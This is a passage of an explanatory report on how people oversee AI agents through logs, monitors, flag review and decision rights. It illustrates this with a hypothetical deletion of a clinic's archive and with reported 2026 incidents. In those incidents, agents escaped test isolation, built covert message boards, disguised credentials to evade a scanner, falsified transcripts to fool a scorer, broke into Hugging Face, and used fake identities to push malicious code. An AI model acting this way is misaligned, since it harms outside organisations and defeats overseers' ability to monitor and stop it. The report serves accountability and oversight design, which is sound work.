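# Human accountability for AI agent actions: logs, review of flagged steps, and who decides what happens next

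## How an agent's action reaches a person who can answer for it

Human accountability for AI agent actions means that people keep track of what AI systems do on their own, step in when something looks wrong, and answer to others for the result. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send requests to other computers. In a report on AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act directly on other systems. A bad command may therefore have already run by the time a person sees it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until somebody uses it.

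Agents take far more actions than anyone can watch, so companies run automated monitors that flag some of those actions for human review. A flag changes nothing until someone with the authority to act sees it, and an organisation can run a monitor for years without appointing such a person.

### Why people stopped approving every step

The obvious safeguard is to have the agent propose each command and run it only after a person has read and approved it. This works well enough for a task of five commands.

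Step-by-step approval by a person no longer suits the tasks that agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled human about two hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, so whoever approves the steps would have to follow a day of expert work in a fraction of a day. Some agents also run for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks.

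People who face a long run of approval prompts stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no systems of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for a product, so engineers guarding their own data may well do better. Still, by June 2026 nearly half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands skip the prompt, which suggests that the prompts do bore people.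 Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for most subscribers. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Someone who reads each prompt carefully can still miss a problem, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI describes a case from internal use in which a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI concluded that it had to judge the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of an agent's steps on one task.

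### One deletion, link by link

Suppose a small hosting company wants to cut its storage bill, so an engineer asks an agent to delete any volumes (virtual disks rented from a cloud provider) that nobody is using. One of the volumes the agent deletes had seen no traffic for a month but held a dental clinic's archive of X-rays.

Eight links connect that deletion to somebody who can answer for it: permission, action, log, monitor, flag, reviewer, decision, and an account to the people affected. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) draw a similar chain in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, from permission to contestation, their word for an affected person's chance to challenge an action and have it reviewed.

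The agent gets its permission from the engineer who set the task and the administrator who issued its credentials, and either could have blocked its access to the clinic's volume. Shi and DiFranzo observe that technical access takes the place of authority if nobody settled what the agent was allowed to delete. In that case, no one can establish afterwards whether the agent broke a rule or did its job when it deleted the volume.

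A real case shows why this link and the next matter. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jer Crane of PocketOS blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Access tokens with broad permissions had let the agent reach across environments, and the cloud provider's interface let a single call wipe a volume and its backups without confirmation.

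When the agent tries to delete a volume, the cloud provider can still prevent the loss by asking for confirmation or by keeping deleted volumes recoverable for some days. People also need to be able to tell afterwards which action mattered. If the agent's closing summary reads "freed two terabytes", it is accurate, but nobody who reads it will think of the clinic.

The log is the stored record of what the agent did, what permission it had, and what happened as a result. The agent's developer builds the logging, and the hosting company decides what to keep. Without a log, the company cannot tell whether the agent, the engineer or an old clean-up script removed the volume.

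A log that nobody reads helps only after somebody complains. To catch problems earlier, a company can use a monitor, an automated system that reads an agent's activity and assesses whether it is a concern. The company's security team would normally set up the monitor and choose what it looks for. Without a monitor, the company learns of the deletion when the clinic calls.

The monitor flags a step or trajectory that may be a concern. A flag does not stop anything by itself. It becomes an alert when it goes to a particular person or team. Someone on the security team has to set up that routing in advance, or the flag will only be stored in a database.

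The reviewer is the person who examines the flag and judges whether the concern is real. Here an on-call engineer would have to find out whether the volume was idle, which probably means waking someone who knows the clinic's account. Without a reviewer, a company has to treat either every flag or no flag as an emergency, and it will soon stop treating any of them as emergencies.

Someone must then decide what to do about the agent. This requires a decision right, which is recognised authority to pause, stop, contain or restart an agent. The reviewer or an on-call manager may hold it. If nobody does, the reviewer can correctly conclude that the agent is destroying customers' data and record this in a ticket, but have no authority to stop it from moving on to the next volume.

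The last step is to answer to the clinic, which never asked for an agent and may not know that one was involved. The hosting company's management can explain what happened, name whoever is responsible for putting it right, and offer to restore the X-rays or compensate the clinic for them. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can hold a complete technical record while the affected person hasn't been notified, has no identifier for the action and has no way to get it corrected. In that case the clinic bears the loss and also has to prove it.

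### Before, during and after

When people enter this chain determines what they can still save. Approval before the action, which suits steps that are hard to undo, could have saved the X-rays. Singapore's government framework for agents, cited by Bengio and colleagues, calls for human approval when a decision is high-stakes, an action is irreversible, behaviour is unusual, or the agent reaches a boundary the user has set. The request has to come before the action, since a confirmation that appears after a deletion cannot prevent it. It also helps to ask people about something they can weigh. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

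In supervision during the work, a person or a monitor follows the agent and can interrupt it with a block or a pause. A block prevents an action from running, and a pause halts the agent until someone decides whether it may continue. Both need a mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with, and Bengio and colleagues include this condition in their definition of interruptibility. People seem to move towards this kind of oversight as they gain experience. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic usage study from February 2026, wrote that new users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. Bengio and colleagues add that experienced users also interrupt the agent more.

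An on-call engineer, however, cannot open an alert, understand it and stop the agent in nine seconds. When an action happens that fast, a person can protect only what the agent has not yet touched, which in the invented case means the second volume and those after it. Protecting the first volume requires a confirmation step or an automatic block, and an automatic block stops legitimate actions when the monitor is wrong.

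Reviewing an agent's action after the fact cannot prevent it. Reviewers read the log in batches or after a complaint, and they can then restore data, narrow the agent's permissions, look for other volumes lost the same way, and gather the facts the clinic is owed.

### What accountability requires

People often use the word "accountability" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration writing about the European Union, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to check against the facts, so he defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor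 may face consequences.

The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can still be an effective forum. But some consequence must be possible, because for Bovens that possibility distinguishes being answerable from merely volunteering information.

In the deletion case the hosting company is the actor, and the clinic is a forum if it can question the company and act on a poor answer, such as by taking its business elsewhere. Bovens's actors are people and organisations, so the agent is not one. It may well produce an explanation of why it chose that volume, which may be useful evidence, but the company still has to answer for giving the agent the credentials.

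Answering for harm is therefore different from causing it. The agent's command destroyed the archive, but the person who owes the clinic an explanation may be a head of operations who was asleep at the time. Answering for harm is also different from legal liability, since courts are just one of at least five kinds of forum that Bovens lists, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones. A contract might free the hosting company from paying damages even though it still owes the clinic an explanation. An insurer might also pay the clinic without anyone explaining what happened.

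The confusion that matters most for agents is mistaking visibility for accountability. Bovens argues that openness gives a forum information but does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise the conduct. Shi and DiFranzo apply this point to agents, arguing that a log may be evidence in the procedure of holding someone to account but is not the procedure itself.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which covers every means of directing conduct, including a plain order to stop. Accountability concerns past conduct, although people who expect questions later tend to behave differently now. An organisation that runs agents needs both. Reviewers can explain why they left an agent running only if they had the power to stop it; otherwise they can only refer the question to whoever withheld that power.

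### Knowing without being able to act

An observation-only monitor can record and flag an agent's actions but cannot pause or block them. If the hosting company ran one on its agent, the monitor could flag the first deletion within a minute and send an alert to a channel that six people read. All six might see that something was wrong, but if none of them had the job of dealing with it, the agent could still delete four more volumes before morning. The company would then have a full record of the deletions, but its position towards the clinic would be worse than if it had run no monitor, at least for the four later volumes, because it could no longer plead that it did not know.

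A person assigned to review alerts may still decide to let an agent's activity continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff looked into an alert and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, weeks before the discovery that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

Public descriptions of agent systems cover monitoring much more often than intervention. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 of them, 46 of which were research papers. Forty clearly described the tools through which the agent acts, and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces of its activity. Only seven clearly described how a concern escalates to someone else, six placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, and two clearly described recovery. One offered affected people a way to challenge an action, but it was a general design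 paper rather than an account of a working agent. A single researcher did the main coding, and researchers have little reason to describe a complaints process in a paper, so the counts cannot show what companies do in private. They do show that outsiders can learn little from public descriptions about who would act on a flag.

OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model, by contrast, follows the whole trajectory. When it detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, a named person who examines the work and decides whether to let it continue. But this user set the task and wants it finished. In the hosting company's case, the user would be the engineer, not the clinic.

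## Two incidents in July 2026: what was flagged and what people did

OpenAI's staff began seeing signs of trouble in May 2026, two months before agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough dates and times to trace who received most of the warnings and what they decided. Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. It stopped the agents within about an hour of its first alert.

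### The test OpenAI was running

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the filters from its public products and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no internet access and no contact with other agents. The agents could still install software from a package store, an internal server that held copies of public software and could itself reach the internet.

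None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those probably have no solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside review of the incident, cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way. Agents that had an impossible task and a large budget looked for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

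### The warnings from May to July

The agents had started exchanging messages during training. On 12 May one of them left a note in the package store asking other agents for a file it was missing. Others found notes like this and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI does not say which team it was, what the team concluded, or whom it told. It also does not say whether the team knew that, on the same day, other agents had used strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July break-in, but agents had already acted on Hugging Face's systems six weeks before anyone there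 noticed an attack.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to something scanning its research network. The on-call responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. They advised that the run did not have to stop. "Advised" is OpenAI's word, and it suggests that someone else had the authority to decide, but the company does not say who. The responders seem to have missed that agents had obtained administrator rights over the store the evening before, and agents kept using those rights for another week.

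The alert of 5 July followed an outage late on 4 July, when the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package store. Responders restoring the store found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken it over. They opened a security incident, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. They also closed the known route to administrator rights and withdrew a login that many research workloads had shared. Sharing a login makes it hard to tell afterwards which agent did what.

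This fixed only part of the problem. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect, and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the store's developer on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues note that somebody at OpenAI approved the restart, but neither they nor the company say who. The new experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

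### The break-in and its discovery

An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, only about three hours after the first runs in Wijk and colleagues' data had started. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get online, and the agent found a way around them. OpenAI does not report that the block alerted anyone. The same day, agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

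Agents began extracting confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruders had touched any OpenAI data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI took a week to learn of its own role.

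The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came after agents had turned to the company's own infrastructure, and it did not directly concern Hugging Face. The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts and permissions at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They also took control of a machine underneath the package store and created a new administrator account.

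On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been investigating the same intruders. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up and had found the name of an OpenAI server.

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes what happened on OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own servers six days before OpenAI's alert.

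OpenAI took another ten days to stop everything. It blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, and ended the research model's training and use on 25 July. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

Staff noticed the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders handling the 5 July incident apparently did not know about either observation. Better detection would also have helped, because no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in these evaluations.

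Each group of responders also seems to have faced a narrow question. On 27 June, the question was whether one run had to stop. The responders may have reasoned that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, that no outside company appeared to be affected, and that stopping would waste an expensive experiment. That would make their advice understandable, but it is a guess, because OpenAI has not published their reasons. The argument against their advice is that the test was safe only if the agents stayed isolated, and the responders had just established that the agents had not. On 5 July, the question was how to repair a compromised server, and the responders answered it within hours.

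Nobody seems to have asked what the models had learned. The research model behind the break-in had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to that model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. It also found agents that had earned a reward after tampering with their environment to finish a task. Replacing the server removed the old messages but left these tendencies in place, which is presumably why the agents built another board in less than a day.

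For the same reason, stopping the run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. The July runs were new, they used a rebuilt server, and the agents got out through different flaws. A halt in June would have helped mainly if it had led to an investigation and the findings had reached whoever approved the restart. The restart on 7 July therefore looks like the most important decision in the sequence. Someone who knew only about the server had good grounds to approve it, but would have had good grounds to refuse if they had also known what colleagues saw in May and June.

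OpenAI's explanation is that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident and can require several specialist teams. The sequence of events supports this, since the messages between agents concerned alignment researchers, the scanning concerned security staff, and the outage looked at first like a reliability problem. OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents and is now adding rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

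OpenAI has been less clear about whether anyone fell short. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead, which concedes that somebody ought to have responded earlier, not just that it was possible. Neither document identifies that person, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its early response.

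### Would OpenAI's later monitor have prevented it?

After the incident, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which automatically reads a model's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. The company says its current system would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

The timing is plausible. The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been reaching the internet for two days and running a message board for a day and a half. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside their task, and that agents keen to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. OpenAI separately tested the automated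 reviewer it offers to customers on a set of runs from the incident. In those preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

It is harder to say how well the monitor would do on an incident OpenAI had not already studied. OpenAI says in its blog post that, for its review of past runs, it used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches). If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI was partly testing the monitor on cases that had shaped it. The company also gives no figure for false positives. In a test with tens of thousands of agents, many of them cheating, a sensitive monitor might have paged the security team all day, with the important page among many others.

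A page sent "more than a day" before the first leak from Hugging Face could still have been too late for others. Agents took over the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before that leak. A page sent 30 hours before the leak would have fitted OpenAI's claim but come about 14 hours after the takeover.

Even a timely page would have needed someone to act on it, and nobody had stopped the run after the alert of 27 June. A day's notice would have given responders ample time to stop the July runs, even if they had taken five and a half hours to begin, as they did on 19 July. Whether they would have decided to stop them depends more on the pause rule that OpenAI has since introduced than on the monitor.

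### What the outside reviewers found

The three outside reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. The reviewers report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

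There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, read most of it. They warn that the model made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so their account may be too charitable to the agents.

Wijk and colleagues differ from OpenAI on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours of setting up the board, but held back because they assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour labelled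 learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them, and searching for solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. The reviewers did not have time to check those labels closely, and the two motives overlap. OpenAI's blog post is closer to the reviewers' account and adds that the company's scorer never made the check the agents were trying to get around.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined showed, in places, a different action from the one the agent had run. A human reviewer who relied on such a transcript would be judging an action that never took place. All the cases the team found were small tests, but they cannot rule out subtler ones. Both accounts could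 be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one Wijk and colleagues received, though neither document confirms this.

Both accounts describe the agents' falsification as aimed at the automated scorer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the review's related finding that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding humans. People who had looked at the right runs would probably have understood them.

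The review also found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. OpenAI's report does not mention this. The reviewers suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which one. Most of the attack therefore died down a day before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, and no one has described a human decision to stop the agents that night.

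The review does not cover the conduct of OpenAI's staff, because its agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and the events of May. The reviewers also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so they could not check the claim about the later monitor. OpenAI is the only source for what responders thought on 27 June and what the person who approved the restart knew. METR has since called for AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. By then it had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

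### The AI Security Institute's incident of 25 to 28 July

AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI disclosed its own. AISI staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Unlike OpenAI, they had given the agents internet access on purpose, because a human attacker would have it.

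In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

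On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code proposal. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

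AISI reports no warning before that one, although the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general network monitoring reacted to the route one agent had taken around a website's restrictions, and would probably have missed an agent that invented people over an ordinary connection. Staff learned how far the behaviour had spread only when they reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand. They found, among other things, that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents had reused its accounts.

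AISI's staff had an easier decision than OpenAI's responders did on 27 June, because the malicious proposal was on a public website, they had 122 runs to deal with instead of a huge experiment, and they had just read about Hugging Face. But two things they did may also explain their speed. The people running the evaluation examined the agent's activity themselves, whereas at OpenAI, as Forlini points out, the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers in charge of the test. AISI's staff also stopped everything before working out the extent of the problem over the following days, while OpenAI's responders investigated in June with the run still going.

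### How Anthropic found its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, rather than an alert, prompted Anthropic to search its old test records for similar incidents. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding the first suspicious transcripts, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in six runs. In each, a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

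The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left them with access. The models assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company it was attacking was real, but continued anyway. In another, a newer research model reached the same conclusion and stopped on its own.

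The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Irregular had not noticed the open connection either, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledges that reading the transcripts more thoroughly, or monitoring the logs as the tests ran, could have revealed the problem sooner. There were only six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so staff reading a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. Anthropic might never have checked these records if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident. Meta also disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

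## Keeping records that show who did what

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic could reconstruct the July incidents because their systems had stored what the agents did. The records had faults, though. Many workloads at OpenAI shared a login, and some transcripts showed actions the agents had not taken. How much a reviewer can learn from a log depends on what details it contains and who wrote them.

### What a log must hold

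A log entry such as "file deleted, 09:31" is of little use to a reviewer, who can't judge the deletion without knowing who asked for it, what permission the agent had, which agent and model version acted, what command it ran, and what changed as a result. If a monitor flagged the deletion, the log should also include the flag, the reviewer's decision, and the reasons for it, so that others can later ask the reviewer to defend the decision.

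The record below is invented. The hosting company from the earlier example has asked an agent to clear old files from a shared disk, and the agent deletes an archive that belongs to the dental clinic.

| Part of the record | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | del-0412, repeated in every entry below | Agent software |
| Request | "Delete export files older than 90 days." A. Moreau, operations engineer, 3 November 2026, 09:12 UTC | Ticket system |
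| Delegated permission | Grant g-207, approved by J. Okafor, storage administrator, 09:15. Covers deleting files in /exports/ that are more than 90 days old. Expires 18:00 | Authorisation server |
| Agent and version | cleanup-agent, instance 7f3, acting for A. Moreau; model version 2026-10-14; instructions version 12; no parent agent | Agent software |
| Tool call | 09:31:07, delete_file; path: /exports/clinic-114/xrays-2019.zip; permanent: no | Agent software |
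| Resulting change | 09:31:08, one 41 GB file moved to the recycling area, recoverable until 3 December | Storage service |
| Flag | 09:31:40, monitor version 5: "possible medical records". Alert sent to the on-call storage engineer | Monitor |
| Review | 09:38, L. Brandt: real concern. Paused the agent; restored the file at 09:44. Reason: "Our contract says we keep these X-rays for ten years. The agent stayed within its grant, but the grant should have excluded this folder." | Ticket system |
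| Notice | 11:05, told the clinic and gave it the reference | Ticket system |

Brandt could see from the permission entry that the agent had done as it was told and that Okafor had approved too much.

A log needs separate entries for a tool call and the change it makes, because an agent can request an action that never happens. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that allows or refuses each tool call and stores its decision before it answers. When Shaw made parts of the system fail, the service stored 287 decisions for requests that got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting. An auditor who treated each stored "allow" as a completed action would have counted too many actions.

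Leaving out one detail can make even a long log useless for answering a particular question. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a log that shows a database query but omits the query's text and the data it returned. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, nobody can use a log with no field for approvals to check whether an agent followed a rule that deletions need prior approval.

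### Judging a log before anyone needs it

Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions for assessing an agent's records. Two of them are action recoverability, which is whether the log records important actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, and lifecycle coverage, which is whether it also records the surrounding phases, such as retries, refusals and approvals. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewords the email and gets a person's approval. If the log contained only the final email, a reviewer wouldn't see that the agent may have worked around the policy.

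Policy checkability is whether an auditor can tell from the log if the agent complied with the policy. Responsibility attribution is whether the log preserves the chain from the user through any agents and tools to the outcome. Evidence integrity is how well the log is protected against later changes, graded as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed.

Nian and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that current systems fall short. Their scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, but it did not measure logging. They argue that a system that accepts unchecked input is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but doesn't show how good the logs in those projects are. Their evidence on delay is more direct. A tool that checked and recorded each action before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, far less than a model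 takes to write its next step. They built both the scanner and this tool themselves, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

Shi and DiFranzo's test is easier to apply because it consists of seven questions about a single action. Some of those questions can't be answered well from the deletion record.

| Stage | Question | Answer from the deletion record |
|---|---|---|
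| Permission | Who delegated the action, what does the permission cover, and when does it end? | Okafor approved deleting old files in one folder until 18:00. |
| Action | Which step had the consequence, and what did it affect? | One delete command removed the clinic's 2019 X-rays. |
| Trace | What evidence connects the request to the effect, and who can see it? | Every entry has the same reference. Nothing shows who may read the record. |
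| Checkpoint | What pauses the agent before the consequence, and who can refuse? | Nothing. The flag came 33 seconds after the command. |
| Validation | What checked the action, using what evidence, and could it stop the action? | A monitor checked the action afterwards and could only flag it. |
| Recovery | What can people undo, who can do it, and by when? | Storage staff could restore the file until 3 December. |
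| Contestation | Who may challenge the action, who reviews the challenge, and what remedy follows? | The clinic has a reference but no named person to complain to. |

The hosting company could have asked most of these questions before it ran the agent, and it would have learned that nobody could stop a deletion. Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking them in advance for each class of action, but they do not expect every action to need all seven safeguards, since an agent that only reads a file leaves nothing to undo.

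### Whose action was it?

The storage service could attribute the deletion to one agent because that agent had its own credentials. If ten agents had shared a key, all their deletions would appear under one name. If the agent had logged in as Moreau, the log would show that Moreau deleted the X-rays, and Moreau would have trouble proving otherwise.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's own log shows only three. The two logs are not enough to tell whether the agent sent the fourth email by a route that its software did not log, the agent's log lost an entry, or a person used the same account.

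An employee's identity can also be a misleading guide to who authorised an action. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, describe security teams at financial firms, where one analyst's request can start work that affects what the firm must report to regulators. They propose attaching a permission record to every task. It lists the organisation, the user and their role, the data and tools the agent may use, how the task began, and when the permission expires. The system refuses any step that arrives without this record, and a later step can narrow the permission but never widen it. Fatouros and colleagues have not yet shown that the design works in production.

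A more general remedy is to give each agent its own identity. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose this in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Every agent would have exactly one identifier, with short-lived credentials cryptographically bound to it. The audit trail would also record which user the agent acts for. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs often use, because anyone with a copy can use them and they "do not convey identity". An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a newer one. Zhao points out that the newer draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but leave out details such as an email's recipient.

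A record of which agent acted does not establish that a person approved the action. In another part of Zhao's case, the agent emails a document to a press address after someone apparently clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The company's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no matching grant. The chat window is part of the agent's own software, so its entry shows only that the software registered a click under the user's account. Zhao would require a grant from the server that specifies the recipient and the exact attachment. One such grant can cover a batch of documents, so people have fewer prompts to answer, but it still cannot show what the approver understood.

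Records are most likely to fail to show who did what when an agent passes work to other agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Even if each company keeps a good log of its own part, the user still cannot tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

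They propose that every participant write its own records and pass along a shared identifier, references to earlier events, and the name of whoever it is acting for. An auditor can then link the records. This works only if the agency and the airline keep the identifier intact and agree to hand over their records, and a user with one unwanted ticket has little power to make them do either.

If the identifiers are lost, an auditor may still be able to work out from the text which agent wrote which passage. Nian and colleagues report on a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's writing for this purpose. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87% of the text correctly. In a test that removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy fell to between 21 and 25%, which was better than the alternatives but too low to justify blaming anyone.

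### What a hash chain can prove

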